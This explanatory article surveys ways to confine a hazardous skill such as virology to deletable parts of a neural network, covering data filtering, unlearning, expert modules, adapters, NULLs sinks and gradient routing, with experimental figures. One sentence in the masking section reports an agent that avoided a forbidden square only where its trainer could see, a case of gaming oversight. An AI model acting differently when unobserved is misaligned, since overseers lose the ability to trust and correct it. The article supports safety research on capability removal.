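# Separate Modules or Masked Gradients: Two Ways to Isolate an Unwanted Skill in a Neural Network

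## Why isolate an unwanted skill, and what the two methods change

A neural network trained on a large body of text learns many skills and stores them in the same set of numbers. Some of those skills can help or harm, depending on who uses them. For example, the virology used to develop a vaccine overlaps with the virology used to build a weapon. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to concentrate a chosen skill in a known part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. Some of these methods give the skill its own components and send the relevant examples through them. Others run every example through the whole network but control which parts each example updates.

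In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a goal in which a vetted biosecurity lab gets a model with advanced virology, everyone else gets the same model without it, and both versions are equally good at everything else. Current practice is coarser. When the AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, a classifier (a smaller program that sorts text into categories) caught almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. An August update cut these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research. Vetted life scientists can apply for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude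 Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, which means the skill is in the weights of both products.

### Why the usual remedies leave a gap

Refusal training teaches a finished model to decline certain requests. It changes how the model uses its knowledge without removing it, so a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) or a little further training can bring the knowledge out again. Classifiers that screen questions and answers also leave the knowledge in place, and they block some harmless questions too, as with Fable 5.

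Unlearning goes further and alters the trained model's weights to damage the skill itself, but the damage tends to be shallow. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied a leading unlearning method called RMU to a model that had learned biology from Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it a little more) on a mix that included biology text. It returned to the level of an untreated model after 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology, whereas a model that had never trained on articles about biology or the neighbouring sciences needed 92 million. *KUDA* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless text, or just storing the weights at lower precision, can restore supposedly erased facts. Newer methods have the same problem. *BLADE* (2026) suppressed its target material better than seven rivals in one test, but the suppression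 weakened after a single pass of fine-tuning on that material.

The remaining option is data filtering, which means finding the examples that teach the skill and leaving them out of training. Isolation methods are usually compared against it because a model that never trained on the material has nothing hidden to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered text. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Filtering also becomes more effective as models get larger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data token by token. Their largest filtered model predicted medical writing no better than an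 unfiltered model would after about 1/7000 of the training computation.

But filtering depends on labels, and good labels are hard to get. When Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered weapons-related text in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they had no labelled documents to test a classifier on, so they generated some with a language model. Their most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run over the whole corpus. With a lighter one, the trained model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the margin over chance. A stricter filter catches more hazardous text but also discards more harmless text. Shilov and colleagues put the hazardous-biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues at 98% recall and 44% precision. It catches nearly every document it should,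 but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Filtering at that level discarded over 8% of the training data.

Filtering also removes the skill for every user. A developer who wants one version with virology and one without has to train two models, and Roland and colleagues needed five full training runs to produce the five combinations of skills in their main comparison. Training one filtered model and then adding the skill to copies of it takes less compute, and they found that this approach was a strong competitor as long as the labels were complete.

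Isolation methods aim to achieve the same result as filtering, but with a single training run on all the data. The developer divides the training examples into *forget data*, which teach the skill that should be removable, and *retain data*, which teach everything else. The developer also sets aside some of the network's weights, called *dedicated weights*, to hold the unwanted skill. The *shared weights* process all inputs and stay in every version of the model. After training, the developer deletes the dedicated weights or sets them to zero, a step called *ablation*. Trusted users get the version that keeps the dedicated weights.

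If isolation works, the ablated model resembles one trained on filtered data, which can still have some ability in the filtered-out domain. In a test on children's stories by Roland and colleagues, a model that had never trained on one of the story topics predicted stories on that topic as well as the full-data model did about 65% of the way through its training (a compute ratio of 0.65), presumably because much of predicting a story is predicting ordinary English. Removal also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous material pasted into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could do this, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of theirs.

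### Which weights compute, and which weights learn

A network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. Large models have billions of them. Training repeats one cycle. In the *forward pass*, the computer runs an example through the formula and obtains an output, which for a language model is a set of probabilities for the next token. The *loss* is a single number that measures how far this output lies from the right answer. The *gradient* gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The *backward pass* calculates all of these rates, working from the output back towards the input, and the training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

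new weight = old weight − η × (gradient for that weight)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A method can intervene at two points in the cycle. *Structural routing* changes the forward pass by choosing which weights compute the output for each example. A weight left out of the forward pass has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and the example does not change it. Any shared weights that are used still learn from the example as usual.

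*Gradient masking* lets every weight contribute to the output, but multiplies some of the gradients by zero or a small number before the training program updates the weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose the mask by the type of data, so that virology text, for instance, changes only the weights set aside for virology. Masking leaves the forward pass unchanged and controls which weights are updated, whereas structural routing controls which weights compute the output.

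The choice of method affects what the dedicated weights must learn. If forget data pass only through their own module, the module has to relearn basic grammar and vocabulary from a small amount of specialist text. If the shared weights also process the forget data, the module can build on what they already encode, but the two parts may come to depend on each other. Many practical methods combine the two approaches. Shilov and colleagues, for example, mask gradients on forget data and switch off the dedicated weights during the forward pass on retain data.

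An experiment by Rathi and Radford shows that computing with a text and learning from it can be separated, though not cleanly. One version of their filter replaced medical tokens with a blank marker. Another kept those tokens in the forward pass and dropped only the gradients from predicting them. To regain medical ability through fine-tuning, the models trained with blanks needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, while the models trained with dropped gradients needed only three times as many. The dropped-gradient models probably needed fewer tokens because medical words still served as context for the ordinary words around them, which let the network learn something about the medical words.

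### A model with two weights

The smallest case that shows why intervention is necessary has two weights and one training example. The output is a + b, where a is a shared weight and b a dedicated one. Both start at 0, the right answer is 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

L = ½(a + b − 1)²

A small increase in a raises the output by the same amount as an equal increase in b, so the two weights have the same gradient:

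∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂b = a + b − 1

The gradient starts at −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes each weight to 0.1 and the output to 0.2. The gradient is now −0.8, so the second step takes each weight to 0.18 and the output to 0.36. The steps keep shrinking as the output nears 1. The weights start equal and receive equal updates, so they stay equal, and training ends at a = b = 0.5.

Deleting b reduces the output to 0.5, so half of the skill was in the shared weight. The deletion looks even less effective when measured by loss, which is 0.125, compared with 0.5 before any training. Three-quarters of the improvement therefore remains. Anyone who fine-tunes the ablated model on the same example starts halfway to the correct output.

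Training worked correctly here, since every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero loss. One such pair, a = 0 and b = 1, would have made the deletion complete. But the loss depends only on the sum, so it is the same for all of these pairs, and gradient descent from an even start ends at an even split.

With more shared weights, ablation achieves still less. Suppose the output is the sum of 32 weights, all starting at 0, with only one dedicated. Training the output to reach 1 brings each weight to 1/32, so ablation removes about 3% of the output. Shilov and colleagues used the same proportion in one of their models, dedicating 1 of 32 attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. A real network is not a plain sum, and its skills do not divide so evenly, but ordinary training still adjusts every weight that can lower the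 loss, whatever the developer meant that weight for.

### Leakage, cost and labels

A successful method should bring a close to 0 and b close to 1. How close it gets depends on *leakage*, the learning from forget data that ends up in the shared weights. In the two-weight model, leakage can be read directly from a. In a real network, researchers measure the loss on forget data after ablation, then run a *relearning test*, in which they fine-tune the ablated model on forget data and see how fast the skill returns. The loss alone can mislead. Rathi and Radford's RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than their filtered models, but it recovered the fastest.

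Restricting which weights may learn can also slow down training on everything else, and deleting weights can disrupt those that remain, because they were trained with the deleted ones in place. When Cloud and colleagues ablated the virology region of one language model, the loss on ordinary web text rose about as much as the loss on virology text, and repairing most of the damage took a short round of further training.

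An example can be mislabelled in two independent ways, because either its routing label or its training target can be wrong. The *routing label* marks the example as forget or retain data, and comes from a classifier or a person. The *training target* is the output the model should learn to produce. For a language model, this is the next token of the text, so it comes from the document itself. Suppose a classifier misses an accurate paper on how a virus spreads between mammals, so the paper isn't marked as forget data. The model still learns accurate virology, but it may store it in the shared weights, which ablation doesn't remove. If the paper instead names the wrong mutation, the model learns something false even when the routing label is correct, because that label only affects where the information is stored.

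Routing labels can also mark harmless data as forget data. If a harmless biology article gets a forget label, useful knowledge goes into the dedicated weights, and ordinary users lose it when those weights are ablated. For safety, the greater worry is *unlabelled forget data*, the examples that a classifier missed or that nobody checked. Under filtering, these examples train the whole model like any others, and in the two-weight model a missing label lets weight *a* start learning again. Large networks can do better than this. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, their isolation method removed the target skills more thoroughly than filtering did.

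## Separating a skill by architecture

Structural routing has an advantage that needs no experiment to establish, because a weight that an example never passes through gets a zero gradient and cannot learn from it, whatever the size of the network or the kind of data. If a developer sends all the forget data through one module and keeps every other weight from learning from them, deleting that module removes everything the network learned from those data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) requires its design to guarantee that removing a module completely removes the data that trained it.

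Confining a skill to a module is hard because the module depends on weights outside it. Text reaches the module through embeddings and attention layers that also process retain data, and if those shared weights train on the forget data too, they can learn part of the skill. The designs below differ largely in how they treat the shared weights while forget data are in use.

### One expert per domain

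In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) modified a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. They replaced every feedforward network with eight parallel ones, called experts, and gave each expert one domain of the training corpus. The domains were newswire, computer science papers, court opinions, medical papers, web text, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. A document's domain label was the dataset it came from.

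For a document from domain d, the output of the layer is

output = Σ g_j × FFN_j(input), where g_j = 1 if j = d, and 0 otherwise

so every token of a court opinion passes through the legal expert in every layer, and the other seven experts get no gradient from it. Attention and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers) stay common to all domains, and every document updates them. Only one expert runs per document, so the computation per token is the same as in an ordinary transformer, although the largest model grew from 1.3 billion to 7 billion parameters.

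New text often arrives without a label. The program can then run all the experts and weight them with Bayes' rule:

p(domain j | text so far) ∝ p(text so far | domain j) × p(domain j)

An expert gets more weight for the next token if it has predicted the text well so far. The developer can remove a domain without any training by leaving its expert out of the mixture.

Gururangan and colleagues tested removal on their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters per processor. They compared the results with those of models retrained from scratch without the domain, which amounts to data filtering. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens. After a successful removal, perplexity should be high on text from the removed domain.

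| Domain tested | All experts active | Its expert removed | Retrained without the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web text | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
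| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing the expert moved perplexity about five-sixths of the way to the retrained model's level. On medical papers, the domain closest to virology, it moved only about two-thirds of the way, while on web text and news articles it went past that level. The comparison is imperfect because the retrained models had an extra expert for out-of-copyright books in place of the missing domain, which may have helped them on general prose.

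Gururangan and colleagues conjecture from these numbers that most domain-specific learning happens inside the experts. They caution that removing an expert doesn't guarantee complete forgetting, because attention and the embeddings were trained on every domain. Perplexity alone doesn't show how much those shared weights retained. Cloud and colleagues found that DEMix also fails to remove the skill when some forget examples lack labels, and Roland and colleagues found that it does badly when one domain has far less data than the rest.

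A second experiment in the DEMix work suggests a way to restore the guarantee. To add a new domain after training, Gururangan and colleagues copied the most suitable existing expert and trained the copy on the new text, with every other weight frozen (held fixed). Their aim was to keep the model from forgetting its old domains, and it could not forget them because none of the old weights changed. For the same reason, deleting the new expert returns the network exactly to its state before training on the new text.

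### FlexOlmo: experts that train apart

Shi and colleagues built a whole model this way. They designed it for hospitals, publishers and other data owners who won't share their text but might train on it themselves and share the resulting weights. The process has four steps.

1. The developer trains an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on public web text, for 1 trillion tokens.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second feedforward expert to every layer, starting from the public expert's weights. The owner then trains only the new expert and its routing numbers, for 50 billion tokens, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen.
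3. The owner also produces a router embedding, a list of numbers that represents the domain. It starts as the average embedding of 1,000 of the owner's documents, and training then adjusts it. The match between this list and a token's internal representation gives the expert's score for that token.
4. The developer puts all the experts side by side and stacks their router embeddings into one table. Each token goes through the four highest-scoring experts of the eight, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

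To remove a dataset, the developer deletes its expert and the matching row of the table. Nothing else in the network ever trained on that data. (The developer can also fine-tune the router after merging, on public text only. Strictly speaking this loosens the guarantee a little, because the remaining rows then adjust to an expert that may later disappear.)

The public expert has to be present while each new one trains. Without it, the separately trained experts diverged too much to work together, and the average score on 24 tasks was 38.8, compared with 46.7 for the full procedure before any router fine-tuning. During training, each new expert competes for tokens only with the public expert, not with the other owners' experts, so Shi and colleagues also subtract a fixed amount from its routing score to keep it from receiving tokens that should go to other experts.

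To test removal, they deleted the news expert. The score for writing news fell, and scores on other tasks hardly changed. This is fairly weak evidence about removing a skill, though, because the public model already scored 76.0 on writing news and the news expert by itself scored only 77.7, so there was little to remove. Mathematics would have been a harder test, since the public model scored 8.2 there and the full model 48.5.

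The guarantee covers a dataset, but a model can learn the same skill from other data. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to remove news from the public text, so any article it missed went into the frozen base, where deleting an expert later can't remove it. The guarantee also doesn't cover a model that still has the expert. In one test, they gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether any of ten continuations nearly reproduced the original. The combined model did so for 0.7% of the documents and the mathematics expert alone for 1.6%. The public model, which had no mathematics training set, did so for 0.1%, presumably where the opening made the rest predictable. An owner with private records would need further protection before sharing an expert.

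### An adapter on a frozen base

An expert in FlexOlmo is a full copy of the feedforward networks. The same guarantee is available with a much smaller module called an adapter. The usual kind comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who were looking for a cheap way to specialise very large models and had no interest in deleting skills. Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying a vector x by a matrix of weights W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ frozen and adds a correction:

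h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is small, so the correction has few weights and can change the output in only r independent directions. A 4,096 by 4,096 W₀ has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 8 together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

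Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the base. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Leaving aside a fixed scaling factor, the gradients for the two small matrices are

∂L/∂B = g(Ax)ᵀ and ∂L/∂A = Bᵀg xᵀ

B starts at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero on the first step, so only B changes on that step and A begins to change afterwards. W₀ also has a gradient, but training never applies it. Subtracting BA after training recovers the original W₀, and Hu and colleagues used this to switch one model quickly between tasks.

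In the two-weight model, if the base trains first without the forget example, the shared weight a stays at 0. Once a is frozen and b is added, training on the example gives b a gradient of b − 1, so b rises to 1 and holds the whole skill. Training both weights together had left half of the output in a. Deleting b now returns the output to 0, and anyone who fine-tunes the remaining model has to train the skill from scratch.

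In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) used adapters for access control. They divided web pages from 21 sites into 21 access groups and trained one LoRA adapter per group on top of an existing model. For each query, a retrieval program picked the closest adapter the user was allowed to use. They tested how well the model predicted the second half of a document from the first. With the Mistral model, perplexity was 1.9 when the user had access to every adapter and 28.2 when the user lacked access to the right one. With Falcon, the figures were 4.2 and 16.1. Removing a document requires retraining only the adapter trained on it, which has less than 0.1% as many weights as the base model.

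For hazardous skills, the weak point of this approach is the base model, because deleting an adapter does not remove what the base has already learned. Fleshman and colleagues started from models that other organisations had trained on large amounts of web text. A developer who wants the skill gone has to control pretraining as well.

Roland and colleagues separated skills by architecture in one of their comparison methods. They trained a base on retain data only, froze it, and then trained one LoRA adapter each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each adapter trained on a mixture of its own domain and general text. If the labels are correct, the base has never trained on forget data, so removing all the adapters leaves a model that data filtering could have produced. A small adapter might not learn a skill well enough for the users who should have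 it, but at 800 million parameters the adapters did. The base with its adapters roughly matched separately filtered models on general text, on the skill that each version kept and on the skills that it lacked. This held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

These conditions suited adapters. Each skill had about 40 million tokens of text in the 800-million-parameter runs, and training went through the corpus once. Roland and colleagues warn that low-rank adapters may run out of capacity with more specialist data or longer fine-tuning. On a frozen base of 100 million parameters, small feedforward modules gave similar results to low-rank adapters with the same number of weights, so the low-rank form itself made little difference at that scale.

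Combining adapters is harder. A vetted laboratory might need both virology and cybersecurity, but when Roland and colleagues switched on all four adapters at once, the model did worse in every category than with the virology adapter alone. Fleshman and colleagues saw a more extreme drop when they combined the two best-matching adapters instead of using only the best one, with perplexity rising from 4.2 to 14.4 on Falcon and from 3.1 to 588 on Gemma. A developer can avoid this by training another adapter for each combination customers want, but then the number of adapters grows quickly.

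A frozen base is also only as clean as its labels, since freezing preserves whatever the base learned from unlabelled forget data.

### The objection that separation blocks joint learning

Training on one kind of text often improves predictions on another. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) argue that full separation loses some of this benefit, because a network cannot build general abilities that draw on all its sources of text if each source updates only its own module. They also note that the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of modules, which is manageable for eight domains but unworkable for millions of documents that might each need removing.

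The practical complaint is hard to answer. The first complaint, that separate modules don't learn jointly, applies to some designs more than others. DEMix does learn jointly in its attention layers and embeddings, which is why it can't guarantee complete removal. The complaint fits FlexOlmo better, since its shared weights learn only from public text. To measure the effect of this restriction, Shi and colleagues compared a four-expert FlexOlmo with an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together. With the same amount of computation, the unrestricted model averaged 46.3 and FlexOlmo 47.8. But mixture-of-experts training takes about twice as much computation per token, so the unrestricted model got through only half the data. When it trained on all the data, with twice the computation, it reached 51.5. Joint learning and the extra computation may each account for some of that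 lead, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

Separating a few broad skills seems to cause only a modest loss, and the adapter results of Roland and colleagues are consistent with this. The objection is stronger when the sources are small and numerous, because a single encyclopedia article, for example, is far too short to train its own module.

### Reserved neurons beside a shared backbone

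Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan's NULLs (natively unlearnable LLMs) design grew out of their earlier work on a narrower problem. Language models often memorise passages that occur many times in their training data, which creates privacy and copyright risks, but dropping the repeats would waste useful text. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), they wanted the model to learn general language from the repeated passages and store the exact wording somewhere it could be removed.

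They divided the hidden neurons of each feedforward network into two groups. Seventy per cent were shared neurons, active on every passage, and the other 30% formed a pool of "sinks". Each passage's identification number determined which three-tenths of the pool were active for it. The remaining sinks were switched off, so they neither affected the output nor learned from the passage. This is structural routing for the sinks. The shared neurons, however, receive the full gradient from every passage, so the argument from zero gradients does not apply to them.

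In the first experiment, 100 short children's stories appeared 128 times each among 20,000 stories that appeared once. A standard model memorised the repeated stories almost perfectly, with a loss near zero. In a model with sinks, switching off all the sinks after training raised the loss on those stories to about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them. With the sinks off, the model still predicted new stories about as well as a standard one. So most of the memorised wording was in the sinks, but a fair amount was in the shared neurons. Results were similar for larger models, of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, on ordinary web text mixed with repeated stories. Removing their sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

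Ghosal and colleagues think forgetting explains why details collect in the sinks even though the shared neurons get the same gradient. Training on a passage reinforces a detail that occurs only there. Training on everything else then disturbs the shared neurons and partly erases the detail. The passage's sinks keep it because they are switched off most of the time.

A small change to the two-weight model illustrates this. Let a be a shared weight and b a sink. On one document both weights are active, so the output is a + b, and the right answer is 1. On all other documents the sink is off, so the output is a, and the right answer is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 as before, training repeatedly takes one step on the first document and then ten on the others. The first step raises both weights to 0.1. The next ten shrink a to about 0.03 and leave b unchanged. After ten such rounds, a is about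 0.02 and b about 0.63. As b approaches 1, the error on the first document disappears, and so does the gradient that raises a. Training therefore moves toward a = 0 and b = 1, the only values that give the right output on every document.

Suppose the other documents contain the same fact, so they also need an output of 1. Training on them drives a to 1, and b shrinks to 0 because no error is left for it to correct. A fact that occurs in many documents therefore ends up in the shared weight, without anyone having to label which facts are general and which are specific.

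The leftover memorisation shows that real networks don't separate so neatly. The method depends on sinks being off most of the time, and isolation broke down when each passage activated 70% of the pool. It also depends on consistent identification numbers. Errors in up to 10% of them did little harm, but at 50% the method isolated much less.

### NULLs and six million Wikipedia articles

Memorization sinks remove all memorised passages at once. Ghosal and colleagues adapted the idea in NULLs so that a developer can remove one source, such as an article, a publisher or a group of related documents, and keep the rest. The training program uses the source's identifier as the starting value for a random-number generator, which picks the sinks for that source. The same identifier always gives the same sinks, so nobody has to store a list. The change adds one multiplication to the code, which sets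 the inactive neurons to zero.

The main experiment used a model of 1 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, with each of about 6 million article titles as a separate source. Every layer had 500 backbone neurons, active on all articles, and 8,000 sinks, of which each article activated 100. Training went through the corpus seven times, about 32 billion tokens in all. Blocking attention between articles in the same stretch of training text kept information from passing from one to another.

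With these sizes, each sink neuron is active on one article in 80, or about 75,000 articles in total, so it receives about one-eightieth of the interference that a backbone neuron does. Two articles share on average only 1.25 of their 100 sinks in a layer, so 8,000 neurons can give each of the 6 million articles a nearly separate combination.

To test what the model had learned, Ghosal and colleagues had GPT-5 turn factual sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. They scored each question with a truth ratio, which is the model's probability for the correct answer divided by its average probability for the wrong ones, adjusted for length. They counted a fact as recalled if the ratio was above 1. They compared three conditions: with the article's own sinks active, with the sinks of the most similar other article active instead, and in a model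 retrained without the article.

They sorted the facts into three kinds:

- *Unique facts* occur in one article, and the retrained model gets them wrong.
- *Inferred facts* also occur in one article, but the retrained model gets them right anyway, presumably from related knowledge.
- *Shared facts* occur in several articles.

With the article's own sinks off, recall of unique facts collapsed, as it had in the retrained model, but inferred and shared facts survived. The inferred facts are the most informative of the three because a method that suppressed everything near the article's subject would have lost them, and the retrained model shows that they should stay. Two standard unlearning methods damaged shared facts about as fast as facts specific to the article.

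Isolation still worked when Ghosal and colleagues varied the number of sinks per article and the size of the sink pool on a quarter of Wikipedia. Giving each article more sinks mainly increased how much the model learned about it. With the sinks on, the average truth ratio rose from about 1 at 50 active sinks to about 5.8 at 250. Shrinking the pool, so that articles shared more sinks, let slightly more article-specific knowledge into the backbone.

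These experiments switched sinks off but left the weights in place. That is enough for a company that runs the model on its own computers, but anyone with a copy of the weights could switch the sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can instead permanently set a source's sinks to zero. Each sink also serves many other articles, so removing one article this way would delete, on average, about 1% of each other article's sinks per layer. The researchers did not test how such deletions add up.

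The larger problem for dangerous skills is that NULLs keeps whatever the network learns from several sources. This makes the method precise for removing a single encyclopedia article, but virology is spread over thousands of papers that repeat one another. If each paper were its own source, the knowledge they share would end up in the backbone, and switching off any one paper's sinks would not remove it. To make that knowledge removable, the developer would have to give all the virology papers a single identifier before training.

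A second experiment comes closer to that case. Ghosal and colleagues treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source, alongside 5,000 clusters of web text. With the books' sinks off, the model predicted the books' text no better than a model trained without them, and it relearned them about as slowly. But the books are full of invented names that rarely appear elsewhere, whereas virology shares much of its vocabulary and reasoning with the rest of biology. The sources also have to be defined before training, and Ghosal and colleagues have no method yet for handling a removal request that doesn't match one of them.

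## Separating a skill by masking gradients

Under structural routing, an unlabelled virology paper goes through only the general-purpose weights, which have to learn its contents even if the virology module already holds them. Gradient masking runs the paper through the whole network, so once the dedicated weights hold some virology, they help predict the unlabelled paper too. This reduces the error and leaves the shared weights less to learn. Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the technique, call this effect *absorption*, and it is central to their case against both separate modules and data filtering.

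In the two-weight model, suppose training starts with labelled forget examples that can update only b. Then b rises to 1 and a stays at 0. The next example is unlabelled and can update both weights. The output a + b is already right, so both gradients are zero and neither weight changes. If the example had gone through a alone, the output would have been 0 and training would have raised a to 1. In practice the two kinds of example arrive mixed together, and absorption is only partial. When labelled and unlabelled examples alternate from the start, a ends at about 0.32, compared with 0.5 under ordinary training.

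Masking also allows joint learning, which fully separate modules do not. It works on any architecture and at any scale down to a single neuron, and it doesn't require choosing which module should handle each question once the model is in use.

Finally, masking does not change the training objective, so it adds no penalty for the network to exploit. A developer could instead penalise the model for predicting virology well, but a network can satisfy such a penalty by exploiting gaps in the labels. In one experiment by Cloud and colleagues, an agent trained with penalties learned to avoid the forbidden square only where the trainer could see which square it had reached.

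### The backward rule

A network's computation can be drawn as a graph. Each node is an intermediate number, and an edge leads from it to every later node that uses it directly. The last node is the loss, L. The backward pass multiplies rates of change along the edges and adds them up wherever edges meet. *Gradient routing* puts an extra factor α on each edge. For training example i, the routed gradient R at a node v is

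R(v) = Σ α_i(v, u) × R(u) × ∂u/∂v, with R(L) = 1

where the sum runs over the nodes u that use v directly. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient on that edge, a fraction weakens it, and a negative number reverses it, so that the update pushes towards a higher loss. The subscript i means that the factors can differ from one example to the next.

Each R is computed from later ones, so blocking an edge also blocks the gradient that would have flowed through it to earlier parts of the network.

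Cloud and colleagues place masks on the outputs of a few layers and use one mask for each broad class of data, such as forget and retain, instead of setting a separate factor for every edge and every example. The extra multiplications add negligible computation.

Masking takes one line of code per layer. Most machine-learning software has a stop-gradient operation, which returns its input unchanged but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. The program multiplies a layer's output by the mask, multiplies a stop-gradient copy by one minus the mask, and adds the two. With a mask of 0.3, the sum is 0.3 of the output plus 0.7 of the copy, which equals the original output. Only the first part passes a gradient back, so the gradient shrinks to 0.3 of its normal size. A mask of −0.75 works the same way, since −0.75 and 1.75 also add to 1.

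### Expand, Route, Ablate

To remove a skill from a language model, Cloud and colleagues use gradient routing in a three-step procedure.

1. *Expand.* The developer adds new components, such as extra neurons or attention heads, to some layers of an untrained model.
2. *Route.* The model trains on all the data. Retain data update everything as usual. On forget data the new components learn at the normal rate, while the old components in those layers learn at a reduced rate, which can even be negative.
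3. *Ablate.* The developer deletes the new components and fine-tunes the model very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

In the main test, the researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on 400,000 simple children's stories. Stories that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the total, were the forget data. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and set the gradient mask separately for each word. "Tree" occurred only in forget stories, so it got the strongest mask, a weight of −0.75 on the original neurons. "The" is common in all the stories, so it trained normally. "Bird" was about four times as frequent in the forget stories as in the others, so it got an intermediate mask.

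Ablating the extra neurons raised the loss on forget stories. Ablating the same neurons in a control model without routing had little effect, so the routing was responsible. When some forget stories had no label, the procedure removed more of the skill than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at retain stories, and the damage grew as more data was routed.

Sample texts show the damage. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained on filtered data wrote fluently but showed no knowledge of what an oak tree was: "He was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob." The ablated model wrote broken sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy." Even in a story with an unrelated opening, it wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", apparently omitting the word "tree".

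Cloud and colleagues worried that the loss might have risen because the old and new neurons were working against each other. At each position in a text, training raises the score of the correct word and lowers the scores of the others. The old neurons aren't trained to raise the score of "tree", but they are still trained to lower it wherever "tree" is wrong. They could learn to suppress the word while the new neurons learn to promote it, and ablation would then leave only the suppression. In preliminary measurements, the ablated model did better than a filtered model on the routed words and worse on the other words in forget stories, whereas suppression alone should have hurt the routed words most. Still, the missing "tree" suggests that some suppression occurred.

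The claim that the objective stays the same is true only of the loss function. A negative mask trains the old neurons to predict certain words badly. Even with a mask of zero, the old neurons learn from only part of the data while the new ones learn from all of it, so the two groups in effect have different objectives.

### Three early demonstrations

The same 2024 work included three smaller experiments, which matter now mainly as the first evidence that masking could control where a network stores what it learns.

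The first experiment used an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that reconstructs the image from it. The images were handwritten digits, and each code had 32 numbers. Training on digits 0–4 could update only the top half of the code, and training on digits 5–9 only the bottom half. A penalty on large code values discouraged the network from storing more than it needed. To check the separation, Cloud and colleagues trained another decoder that received only the bottom half and could not influence the encoder. The table gives this decoder's average error per pixel.

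| How the encoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| All digits, no routing or penalty | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| All digits, penalty only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Only digits 5–9, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only digits 5–9, with penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| All digits, routing and penalty | 0.32 | 0.08 |

With routing and the penalty, the decoder could redraw 5–9 but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. The third row shows that filtering the training data may not remove a skill. An encoder that had never trained on 0–4 still captured them well enough for a decoder to redraw them, presumably because digits share so many strokes. Routing without the penalty didn't separate the groups either, so the separation depended heavily on the penalty. In a harder version, where digits 0–4 could update both halves, a stronger penalty on the bottom half gave errors of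 0.23 and 0.13, a weaker but still clear separation. The method also split an image classifier with 100 categories, but it significantly reduced the classifier's accuracy.

The second experiment used a 303-million-parameter language model. The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Normally no single entry has an obvious meaning. Whenever the next word was "California", Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient through every entry except the first, in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output word most closely aligned with the first entry was "California", followed by variants of it and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, none of which had been routed.

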